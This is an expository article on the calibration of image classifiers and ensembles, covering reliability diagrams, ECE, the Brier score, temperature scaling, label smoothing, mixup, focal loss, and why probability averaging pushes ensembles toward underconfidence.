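# Calibration of ensemble predictions: reliability diagrams, underconfident networks and the effect of adding members

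## Confidence, accuracy and the reliability diagram

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as medical scans into healthy and diseased. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which choose a class and also return a probability for every class. A hospital might let software clear a scan if its probability of being healthy is 0.99 and send it to a radiologist if the probability is 0.70. This works only if scans cleared at 0.99 turn out to be healthy about 99 times in 100. Calibration is this agreement between predicted probability and observed frequency.

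Engineers often train several networks, called an ensemble, for the same task and average their outputs, because the average tends to make fewer mistakes than a single network. Averaging changes both the confidence and the accuracy of the predictions, but not by the same amount, so an ensemble can be more accurate than its members but worse calibrated. The reliability diagram is the usual tool for comparing confidence with accuracy.

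### From logits to confidence

For each input, the last layer of a network produces one raw score per class, called a logit. Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. With K classes and logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

If a network outputs logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the first class, and its confidence is 0.67, the probability of that class. Confidence is always the largest of the K class probabilities, so it cannot fall below 1/K.

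This arithmetic does not ensure that predictions made with a confidence of 0.67 are correct 67% of the time, and the number depends partly on chance during training. *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* (Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki, 2026) examined 100 classifiers that started from different random weights. For one difficult picture of an automobile, the probability of the correct class varied widely between networks.

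The standard definition of calibration for neural networks comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct, and likewise at every other level. In symbols, with Ŷ the predicted class, Y the true one and P̂ the confidence,

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

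Calibration is a property of a set of predictions. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points out that a single prediction can only be right or wrong, so a confidence of 0.7 is off by 0.3 if the prediction is right and by 0.7 if it is wrong. With ten predictions at 0.7, confidence matches accuracy perfectly if seven are correct. The definition also covers only the predicted class. If a self-driving car's network gives 0.7 to "no creature" on the road, it matters whether the remaining 0.3 is on "animal" or "person", but the definition doesn't take this into account. Stricter versions require the match for each class separately or for the whole list of probabilities at once. Lane describes the version for the predicted class as the most common, and reliability diagrams usually show that one.

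### Building the diagram

A reliability diagram is based on predictions for test inputs with known labels. Each prediction has a confidence and is either correct or incorrect. Hardly any two predictions have exactly the same confidence, so one cannot measure accuracy at a single value such as 0.8137. Instead, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence. Guo and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, 15 of them in their main results. The diagram plots the share of correct predictions in each bin against the bin's mean confidence.

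If confidence and accuracy agree, the points fall on the diagonal. A point above the diagonal means the model is underconfident in that bin, because its predictions are right more often than their confidence implies. A point below the diagonal means the model is overconfident. Some diagrams use bars and others use points joined by a line. The points are sometimes placed at the middle of each bin, but Lane recommends placing them at the mean confidence, because predictions may crowd toward one end of a bin. With few predictions, the number of bins can also change how the diagram looks.

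Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions, and to keep the binning trivial suppose it uses only three levels of confidence.

| Predictions | Confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Accuracy minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.60 | 150 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 270 | 0.90 | +0.10 |
| 500 | 0.95 | 490 | 0.98 | +0.03 |
| All 1,000 | 0.835 (mean) | 910 | 0.91 | +0.075 |

All three points lie above the diagonal, so this model is underconfident throughout. It is right 91% of the time, but its mean confidence is only 0.835. If a user sends every prediction with confidence below 0.85 to a human for checking, this mismatch creates unnecessary work, because 420 of the 500 cases the human receives were already right.

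Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, use a variant that plots accuracy minus confidence against confidence. A calibrated model gives a flat line at zero, an underconfident model a curve above zero, and an overconfident model a curve below it. The example's points sit at +0.15, +0.10 and +0.03. The variant is easier to read at high confidence, where the ordinary diagram has almost no room above the diagonal. At a confidence of 0.95, accuracy can exceed confidence by at most 0.05. A gap of 0.03 there looks negligible on the ordinary diagram, but it means that the model errs 2% of the time when its confidence implies 5%.

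The most common numerical summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It is the average size of the gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

Here M is the number of bins, n_m is the number of predictions in bin m, N is the total number of predictions, and acc_m and conf_m are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. For the 1,000 predictions, this gives 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.075.

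That equals the overall difference between accuracy and mean confidence, 0.91 − 0.835, but only because all three gaps have the same sign. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives an example of nine predictions where the signs differ. At confidences between 0.6 and 0.8, the model is underconfident, with a mean confidence of 0.69 and an accuracy of 0.75. Above 0.8 it is overconfident, with a mean confidence of 0.87 and an accuracy of 0.67. The ECE is about 0.104, but accuracy and mean confidence over all nine predictions differ by less than 0.05.

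The absolute value in the formula also discards the direction of the error. An underconfident model and an overconfident one can both have an ECE of 0.075, but they need opposite corrections. The diagram or the signed gaps show which correction is needed. The diagram does not show how many predictions fall in each bin, although ECE takes these counts into account.

### Rain forecasts and the useless forecaster

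The reliability diagram comes from meteorology. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) reproduces a 1920 table in which the forecaster Hallenbeck grouped 123 forecasts into ten bins and compared each bin with how often it rained. Plotting the table as a diagram shows that the higher forecasts were about 10% too low. In 1965 the US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities nationwide, which produced very large sets of forecasts to evaluate, as *Probability forecasting in meteorology* notes. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from American programs that weather forecasters could produce such probabilities reliably. Machine-learning papers usually trace the diagram to 1983 work by the statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg; *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine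 Learning Models* (2025) credits them with bringing it "to the limelight". According to *VOLTA* (2026), the diagram's wide use for neural networks dates from the work of Guo and colleagues.

Weather diagrams are read slightly differently because they plot the probability of one fixed event, such as rain, so the horizontal axis starts at 0. An underconfident rain forecaster, whose probabilities stay too close to the middle, produces points above the diagonal on the right and below it on the left. A classifier's diagram plots the probability of whichever class the network picked, so underconfidence always produces points above the diagonal.

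In *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (1983), DeGroot and Fienberg also described the main limit of calibration as a standard, which is that a forecaster can be "well-calibrated but clearly useless". If it rains in a town on 30% of days and a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every morning, all the forecasts fall in one bin. It rains on 30% of the days in that bin, so the only point on the diagram lies exactly on the diagonal.

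The same thing can happen with a classifier. Pavlovic's example has ten images, of which seven show cats, two dogs and one a toad. A model that answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 every time has an ECE of 0 without using anything in the images. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki give a less artificial case. One of their networks trained badly and gave nearly equal probability to every class. Its accuracy fell to chance, but its confidence fell too, so its ECE looked small. A low ECE is therefore not evidence of a good classifier unless the accuracy is reported with it.

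### The Brier score

A proper scoring rule avoids this trap, because its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. The oldest in common use is the Brier score, the mean squared distance between the probabilities and what happened. Write p_ik for the probability that the model gives to class k on input i, and let y_ik be 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Then

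$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

Lower is better. With two classes many authors count only one of them, which halves the number and leaves (x − y)² for a forecast x of an event that happens (y = 1) or does not (y = 0). A line of algebra shows why the rule is proper. If the true probability is q, the expected score of a forecast x is

$$q(1-x)^2 + (1-q)x^2 = (x-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

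The forecaster controls only the first term, which vanishes when x = q.

The same identity, applied to each bin with q as the observed frequency, separates calibration from usefulness. The first term measures miscalibration, and the second, which statisticians call refinement, measures how uncertain the outcome remains given the forecast. DeGroot and Fienberg proved that every strictly proper score splits in this way, and Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, argue that one should judge forecasters by the Brier score because it includes refinement. The forecaster who always announces 30% has a calibration term of 0 and a refinement term of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, whereas one who knows each day's weather in advance scores 0 on both.

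If the 1,000 predictions come from a two-class problem, their Brier score in the halved form is about 0.082, of which 0.008 is miscalibration and 0.074 is refinement. Although the model is visibly underconfident at every level, about nine tenths of the score comes from uncertainty that changing the three confidence values could not remove. Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class, is also a proper scoring rule, and most classifiers minimize it in training.

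### Temperature scaling

When a model is miscalibrated, one can often correct its confidence without retraining it. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for this purpose, divides all the logits by one positive number T before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + e^{z_2/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 moves them further apart. With the earlier logits of 2, 1 and 0, the confidence of 0.67 drops to 0.51 at T = 2 and rises to 0.87 at T = 0.5. The order of the classes stays the same, so the predicted class and the accuracy do not change. To choose T, one keeps the network's weights fixed and finds the value that gives the lowest log loss on labeled data held out from training.

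In 2017, correcting a network's calibration mostly meant lowering its confidence. Guo and colleagues tested a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and found it heavily overconfident. Temperature scaling cut its ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Newer networks may not be overconfident. Lane reports later findings that recent designs, especially those without convolutions (the local filters of earlier image networks), are among the best calibrated.

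The underconfident example needs a T below 1. If the problem has two classes, the best value for these 1,000 predictions is close to 2/3, which moves the three confidence levels from 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 to about 0.65, 0.89 and 0.99. ECE falls from 0.075 to about 0.03. Some error remains because the three groups need different temperatures (roughly 0.37, 0.63 and 0.76) and the method allows only one. The first group stays underconfident, and the last becomes slightly overconfident.

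Temperature scaling also works directly on probabilities. Each probability is raised to the power 1/T, and the results are divided by their sum so that they add up to 1. This is convenient for an ensemble because averaging its members' probabilities doesn't produce logits.

### Ensembles and probability averaging

An ensemble is a set of trained networks, its members, whose predictions one combines into a single prediction. In a deep ensemble the members share one design and differ because each trained separately from its own random starting weights. The usual way to combine K members (K now counts networks, not classes) is probability averaging, also known as linear pooling, which takes the plain mean of their probabilities for each class:

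$$\bar{p}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\left(p^{(1)}(x) + \dots + p^{(K)}(x)\right)$$

An ensemble can combine its members' predictions by averaging their probabilities. If one member gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the ensemble's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and its confidence is the largest of these, 0.6. Other rules, such as averaging the logits, also produce a list of probabilities, so one can bin an ensemble's predictions in the same way as a member's and draw both reliability curves on the same axes.

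## Single networks that are underconfident, from blended labels to recent image classifiers

For several years after 2017, most researchers assumed that deep networks are overconfident. The 110-layer network that Guo and colleagues found overconfident on CIFAR-100 was a ResNet, a convolutional design from 2015. On the same images, a 5-layer network from 1998 had a mean confidence close to its accuracy. The team's networks for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, had ECEs of about 0.05 to 0.06. Some newer image classifiers are underconfident, and several common training methods push networks toward underconfidence.

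The usual explanation for overconfidence starts from the log loss. Raising the true class's probability from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the loss on that image from 0.105 to 0.010. Once a network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence, and a large network can do this across the whole training set. Its accuracy on new images does not rise to match. In one of Guo and colleagues' training runs, the log loss on test images rose late in training while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. Deeper and wider networks had higher ECEs, although the team did not claim to have proved why.

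*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) measured 180 models from 16 families and found that the trend had not continued. Vision Transformers (ViT), which process an image as a sequence of patches, were more accurate and better calibrated than the older networks. Most models were still slightly overconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but one family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was strongly underconfident. It was also the only family trained with label smoothing, which softens the training labels.

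In a footnote to *Wisdom of Committees*, Wang, Kondratyuk and colleagues (2020) also report that four of their networks, including a 50-layer ResNet and a video classifier, were right slightly more often than their confidence implied. They too suspected that label smoothing was the cause but did not test it.

### ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA on ImageNet

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that a group of recent networks was underconfident. They compared three older designs (ResNet, ViT and the Swin Transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design features from transformers. BEiT and EVA are transformers that first learn to fill in masked parts of images. They downloaded one trained version of each design from a public library, tested it on 90% of ImageNet's validation images and kept the other 10%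 for fitting corrections such as temperature scaling.

The newer networks were more accurate but had higher calibration errors. The team gives these figures for one network from each group:

| Network | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 86.2% | 0.094 | 0.016 |
| ViT | 81.8% | 0.038 | 0.021 |

In the reliability diagrams, the older networks tended toward overconfidence and the newer ones toward underconfidence. This pattern stayed the same with 25 and 50 bins instead of 15. If ConvNeXt was underconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was only about 0.77.

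Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE to a sixth of its original value and ViT's to a little over half, which left ConvNeXt with a slightly lower ECE. Most of ConvNeXt's error was therefore a general lack of confidence that a single temperature below 1 could correct. Someone with a few thousand labeled images for fitting the temperature can choose the more accurate network without getting worse calibration.

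Even without a correction, accuracy often matters more than calibration. Minderer and colleagues simulated a system that either accepts a network's answer or, when confidence is low, passes the image on for a fixed penalty. They compared two networks from one family, one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower but an ECE 0.009 higher. The more accurate network had a lower total penalty at every pass-on rate up to 70%. This result may not carry over to ConvNeXt and ViT, whose uncorrected ECEs differ by six times as much and whose accuracies differ by less.

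*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) reports a similar split by training method. Networks trained on labeled images were slightly underconfident, whereas CLIP models, which learn from images paired with text, were overconfident. But ConvNeXt was better calibrated than ViT on ImageNet, the reverse of Hekler and colleagues' ranking. Design alone therefore does not determine calibration, and the 2023 study suggests that training data and objectives may matter more.

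### Label smoothing

An ordinary training label gives probability 1 to the true class and 0 to every other class. Label smoothing takes a small share a of that probability and spreads it evenly over all K classes. The targets become

$$t_{\text{true}} = 1 - a + \frac{a}{K}, \qquad t_{\text{other}} = \frac{a}{K}$$

With a = 0.1 and K = 10, the target is 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the other nine.

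The log loss against these targets is lowest when the network outputs exactly the targets, which happens when the true class's logit exceeds each of the others by log 91, or about 4.5. With ordinary labels, no finite gap minimizes the loss, because finite logits never give a probability of exactly 1 and a larger gap always lowers the loss a little more.

The same amount of smoothing can make an accurate network underconfident and leave an inaccurate one overconfident. Suppose a network has learned to output a confidence of 0.91 on its training images and does the same on new ones. It is underconfident by 0.06 if it is right on 97% of the new images, but still overconfident by 0.11 if it is right on only 80%.

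The arithmetic also covers ambiguous images. If the predicted class is correct with probability q, the average of its smoothed targets is (1 − a)q + a/K. A network that learns this average is underconfident by

$$q - \left[(1-a)q + \frac{a}{K}\right] = a\left(q - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

The gap grows with q, so smoothing lowers confidence most on the easiest images. At q = 0.97 the network outputs about 0.88.

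Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, found that smoothing improved calibration. For a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a = 0.05 cut the ECE from 0.150 to 0.024. For a network on ImageNet, a = 0.1 cut it from 0.071 to 0.035. Both networks were overconfident without smoothing, with accuracies of about 72% and 81%, so lowering their confidence could bring it closer to their accuracy. Temperature scaling without smoothing did slightly better on both, with ECEs of 0.021 and 0.022.

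Minderer and colleagues tested the effect directly by training copies of one design, EfficientNet-B4, with different amounts of smoothing. More smoothing lowered confidence. Before temperature scaling, the smoothed networks had the lowest ECEs on corrupted images, and the best amount of smoothing depended on how severe the corruption was. After every network was temperature-scaled using clean images, the networks trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity. Smoothing had adjusted confidence as a temperature does, but without being fitted to data. For calibration, the team recommends training without smoothing and rescaling afterwards.

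Smoothing only lowers confidence, so it cannot help a network that is already underconfident. *FedLAS* (2026) lists this as a limitation and proposes setting the amount of smoothing separately for each training example.

### Mixup

Mixup blends the images as well as the labels. It takes two training examples at random, draws a number λ between 0 and 1, and trains the network on

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

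With λ = 0.7, each pixel of the new image takes 70% of its value from the cat picture and 30% from the dog picture, and the label is 0.7 "cat" and 0.3 "dog". *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes this as label smoothing with an amount of smoothing that varies by example.

Mixup can cause underconfidence because the network is trained on blended images, where it learns to leave some probability for a second class, but is then used on clean ones. If λ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 and the two classes differ, the larger share averages 0.75. Most clean images call for a probability close to 1, but the network's confidence stays too low to the extent that it can't distinguish them from slight blends. Unlike label smoothing, mixup puts no fixed ceiling on the target, so the size of the effect depends on how the network generalizes from blends to clean images.

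Experiments support parts of this account. *On Mixup Training* (2019) found that blending only the images did not improve calibration as much, so the blended labels contribute significantly. *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) concluded that mixup does not ensure calibrated probabilities. As with label smoothing, whether lower confidence helps depends on how confident the network was to begin with. *ADC-RANet* (2026) uses mixup to correct an overconfident network that can stop early on easy images. Its excess confidence had made it stop too soon on images it misclassified. Rahaman and Thiery studied ensembles of networks trained with mixup.

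### Focal loss and weight decay

Focal loss changes the loss function instead of the labels. If the network gives probability p to the true class, the loss is

$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

With γ = 0, focal loss is the ordinary log loss. With γ = 2, the extra factor (1 − p)^γ is 0.01 at p = 0.9, so an image that the network already classifies confidently adds almost nothing to the loss. Engineers use focal loss to concentrate training on hard or rare cases, but raising a probability from 0.9 to 0.99 then barely reduces the loss.

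Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* that a network that minimizes focal loss perfectly still picks the most probable class. However, its probabilities are generally not the true ones, because focal loss is not a strictly proper scoring rule when γ is above 0. Any confidence above 0.5 is too low, except at certainty. With many classes, very low confidences can be too high.

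Their analysis also gives the size of the error. Define

$$\varphi(v) = (1-v)^{\gamma} - \gamma(1-v)^{\gamma-1}\,v\log v$$

At the minimum, the true probability of each class is proportional to v/φ(v), where v is the network's output for that class. In a two-class problem with γ = 2, an output of 0.6 corresponds to a true probability of 0.75, and an output of 0.8 corresponds to 0.98. Applying this formula to the outputs recovers the true probabilities without changing the predicted class.

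Other researchers had found that focal loss improved calibration in practice. Charoenphakdee and colleagues explain that real networks tend to be overconfident because their training data is limited, and focal loss offsets some of that overconfidence. The theorem concerns an ideal network, so it does not show that any particular trained network will be underconfident.

Weight decay, an older form of regularization, penalizes large weights. Smaller weights tend to produce smaller logits, which bring the probabilities closer together. Guo and colleagues increased weight decay on a 110-layer ResNet and found that calibration kept improving well after accuracy had peaked. At the strongest setting the ECE rose slightly, which they thought might be an artifact of poor training. The experiment links stronger regularization with better calibration in an overconfident network, but it does not show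 that weight decay alone makes a network underconfident.

### Possible causes in the recent networks

Hekler and colleagues did not test why ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA are underconfident. They suggest that the causes may include the networks' design, the scale and variety of the data used for pretraining (training on a large general collection first), and the augmentation and regularization methods. One recent regularization method they cite is CutMix, a relative of mixup that pastes part of one image into another and blends the labels accordingly. Separating these possible causes would require training many large networks that differ in one respect at a time.

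A rough calculation shows that label smoothing could account for the gap. By the formula above, smoothing with a = 0.1 over 1,000 classes would make an otherwise calibrated network with 86.2% accuracy underconfident by 0.1 × (0.862 − 0.001), or about 0.086, which is close to ConvNeXt's ECE of 0.094. The match may be a coincidence, because a real network does not learn its targets exactly and other methods also affect its confidence.

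The ResNet results also suggest that training affects whether a network is underconfident. Wang and colleagues found a 50-layer ResNet slightly underconfident after training with label smoothing, while Hekler and colleagues place the same design in their overconfident group.

Minderer and colleagues pretrained one family of networks on collections of 1.3 million to 300 million images and found no consistent effect on calibration. For the smallest network, the ECE was between 0.018 and 0.019 each time. These values were measured after temperature scaling, which removes a general lack of confidence, so they are less useful for judging whether pretraining makes a network underconfident.

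### Why distribution shift can lower the error

Networks often have to classify images unlike those they trained on, such as blurred photographs or scans from a new machine. Under such a distribution shift, accuracy usually falls more than confidence does. This makes an overconfident network more overconfident, but at first it brings an underconfident one closer to calibration, even though that network also makes more mistakes.

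The following invented figures show an underconfident network before and after temperature scaling fitted on ordinary images.

| | Ordinary images | Mild shift | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Original confidence | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Accuracy minus original confidence | +0.09 | +0.05 | −0.06 |
| Rescaled confidence | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy minus rescaled confidence | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.18 |

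The original network looks better calibrated under either shift than on ordinary images, because its underconfidence offsets the effect of the shift. Temperature scaling removes the calibration error on ordinary images, but it also removes this offset.

Hekler and colleagues found this pattern on ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 new photographs collected using ImageNet's original procedure. Compared with ordinary ImageNet, ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower for the newer networks and 0.016 to 0.051 higher for the older ones. On ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, fog and other corruptions at five levels of severity, the newer networks' ECE fell as the corruption grew worse.

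Temperature scaling fitted on clean images then made calibration worse in some cases. At the two highest levels of corruption, it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034. It improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet misclassifies them.

A falling ECE is weak evidence that a network handles shift well. Minderer and colleagues had seen the same fall in the underconfident EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family and described those networks as biased toward a high level of shift. After temperature scaling on clean images, their calibration error rose with the severity of the corruption, as it did for every other family. The newer networks in the 2025 study, however, seem to have some advantage beyond this bias. Their confidence rose less relative to their accuracy than the older networks' did, and their ECEs after correction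 were lower even under severe shift.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, found a similar trade-off when they varied the training method. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, from wildlife photographs to mammograms. One method combined label smoothing with entropy regularization, which rewards a network for spreading its probability over more classes. Among networks trained from scratch and left uncorrected, this method gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, but calibration on ordinary test data was often worse. Lower confidence would have this effect, but ECE does not distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence, so we cannot confirm from the scores alone that the networks were underconfident.

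### Biomedical images

The ImageNet findings did not hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues adapted ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT to breast ultrasounds, skin lesion images, retinal scans and chest X-rays. The four datasets ranged from 780 to about 109,000 images and had between two and seven classes. On all four, the two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers, so the older and newer designs no longer fell into separate groups.

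The team also corrupted the skin images, and the calibration error of all four networks rose along with their classification error. ConvNeXt and BEiT had behaved differently on ImageNet, and the team infers that their apparent robustness there came from training, particularly pretraining on many similar images, rather than from their designs. The inference is reasonable, but the medical tasks also differ from ImageNet in the number of classes and the amount of data, and the experiment did not vary these separately.

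Some recent image classifiers are overconfident. The early-stopping network in *ADC-RANet* was overconfident at every point where it could stop. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that large pretrained models for satellite images were overconfident when heavy simulated cloud covered the scene. Temperature scaling fitted on clear images made almost no difference, with one model's ECE at 0.400 before and 0.403 after. Both studies used different networks and tasks from the 2025 comparison, so they limit how far its ImageNet result generalizes but don't contradict it.

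## Why averaging lowers confidence, shown on small datasets and mixup training

Averaging made calibration worse in experiments that began with calibrated or underconfident networks. Many researchers had expected an ensemble to be better calibrated than its members, and *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) still describes deep ensembles as usually more accurate and better calibrated than any single member. Two widely used studies from the late 2010s, before these experiments, supported this view, but most of the networks they tested were overconfident.

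### The evidence that ensembles improve calibration

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed deep ensembles, which average the predicted probabilities of about five networks. In their largest test, on ImageNet, going from one network to ten cut the error rate from 22.2% to 18.7%, the log loss from 0.959 to 0.789 and the Brier score from 0.317 to 0.275. On smaller image sets, they also took the better log loss and Brier score as signs of good calibration. They did not report ECE for these classifiers.

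Log loss and the Brier score reward accuracy as well as calibration, so they can improve while calibration gets worse. McAfee and Barnes (2025) note in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* that an averaged prediction's log loss or Brier score is never worse than the mean of its members' scores. This is true whether or not the ensemble is calibrated.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on pictures of letters. Larger ensembles spread their probability more evenly over the ten digits, which is desirable when none of the digits is correct. This shows that averaging lowers confidence on unfamiliar inputs, but not whether confidence matches accuracy on familiar ones.

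In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured the ECE of ten-network ensembles, single networks and several other methods on images with 16 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the median ECE over the corrupted sets was 12.7% for a single network and 3.7% for an ensemble. On ImageNet it was 10.2% and 3.2%. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its calibration under medium or heavy corruption, so the ensemble's larger total size does not explain its advantage.

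The advantage was largest under heavy corruption, where single networks are usually most overconfident. Under mild corruption, ECE was low for most methods. The team augmented its training images only with random flips and crops, which leave the labels unchanged, so the labels did not push the networks toward underconfidence. The ensemble's advantage disappeared on one dataset, which was for predicting clicks on advertisements. The ensemble's median ECE there was 10.0%, compared with 9.7% for a single network, although the ensemble had the better Brier score.

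### The confidence of an average

A short argument shows why averaging lowers confidence. Let c be the class that the ensemble predicts for some image. The ensemble's confidence is the mean of the probabilities that its members give to c. No member can give c more than it gives its own favorite class, so the mean for c cannot exceed the mean of the members' confidences:

$$\max_c \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p^{(k)}_c \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_c\, p^{(k)}_c$$

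The two sides are equal if no member gives another class a higher probability than c. If any member does, the ensemble's confidence is lower. Suppose three members classify one image as follows.

| | Cat | Dog | Toad | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Member 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Member 3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Ensemble | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

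The members' mean confidence is 0.7, but the ensemble's is 0.6, because member 2 gives "cat" only 0.3. In a more extreme case, three members each give 0.8 to a different class and 0.1 to each of the other two, so the ensemble gives every class one third.

If the picture shows a cat, two of the three members are right and so is the ensemble. The two correct members outweigh member 2's mistake, but the disagreement lowers the ensemble's confidence. If the picture shows a dog, only member 2 is right and the ensemble is wrong. Over a whole test set, however, an ensemble is usually more accurate than its average member.

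The combined effect is easiest to see in the signed gap, accuracy minus mean confidence, which is positive for an underconfident model. Write A and C for the ensemble's accuracy and mean confidence, and A_m and C_m for the averages of its members' accuracies and mean confidences. Then

$$A - C = (A_m - C_m) + (A - A_m) + (C_m - C)$$

The first term on the right is the members' average gap. The second is the gain in accuracy, which is usually positive. The third is the fall in confidence, which by the inequality is never negative. An ensemble that is at least as accurate as its average member therefore has a signed gap at least as large as the members' average. Averaging shifts the gap toward underconfidence, and the gap gets closer to zero only if the members were overconfident.

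On an image where all members favor the same class, both changes are zero because the ensemble makes the same prediction as its members, with their mean confidence. The overall gap therefore shifts only because of images on which members favor different classes.

In *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, Wu and Gales (2021) state the inequality for any group of images with similar ensemble confidence. It therefore holds within each bin of the ensemble's reliability diagram as well as over the whole test set. The members' own diagrams group the images differently, so averaging their curves does not give the ensemble's curve.

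### Disagreement about probabilities

Members can also disagree about how likely a class is while all favoring it. Entropy reflects this kind of disagreement, but confidence does not. Entropy, the sum of −p log p over the classes, measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability. It is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely. Rahaman and Thiery point out that the entropy of the averaged prediction is at least the mean entropy of the members. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) measures disagreement as the difference between the two.

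Suppose one member gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.61, with "dog" the only other class. The ensemble's confidence is 0.80, the mean of the two. Its entropy is 0.50, while the members' entropies are 0.06 and 0.67, with a mean of 0.36. The remaining 0.14 comes from the members' disagreement.

For problems with two classes, Rahaman and Thiery give a score that measures the effect of disagreement exactly. Let p be the predicted probability of the first class, and let y be 1 if that class is correct and 0 otherwise. The deviation-from-calibration score, or DC, is

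$$\text{DC}(p) = E\left[(y-p)^2 - p(1-p)\right]$$

where E is the average over the data. The first term is the halved Brier score. The second is the Brier score that the model would have if its probabilities were correct. An underconfident model does better than its own probabilities imply, so its DC is negative, and an overconfident model has a positive DC.

The score is closely related to the gaps on a reliability diagram. Because y is 0 or 1, y² equals y, and the expression in the brackets factors into (1 − 2p)(y − p). In terms of the confidence c, and with r equal to 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, this gives

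$$\text{DC} = -E\left[(2c-1)(r-c)\right]$$

DC is thus an average of confidence minus accuracy that gives more weight to confident predictions. If the 1,000 underconfident predictions from the first section come from a two-class problem, their DC is −(0.2 × 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.03), or about −0.038.

To find the DC of an ensemble, multiply out the original expression:

$$(y-p)^2 - p(1-p) = y - p - 2yp + 2p^2$$

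Averaging the members' probabilities has the same effect on the first three terms as averaging the terms themselves, because none of them contains p². Only the last term behaves differently. The square of a mean is smaller than the mean of the squares, and the difference is the variance. If V is the variance of the members' probabilities around their mean, averaged over the data, then

$$\text{DC}(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{DC}(p^{(k)}) - 2V$$

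Rahaman and Thiery write 2V in another form, as the mean squared difference between members' probabilities over all ordered pairs of members:

$$2V = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} E\left[(p^{(i)}-p^{(j)})^2\right]$$

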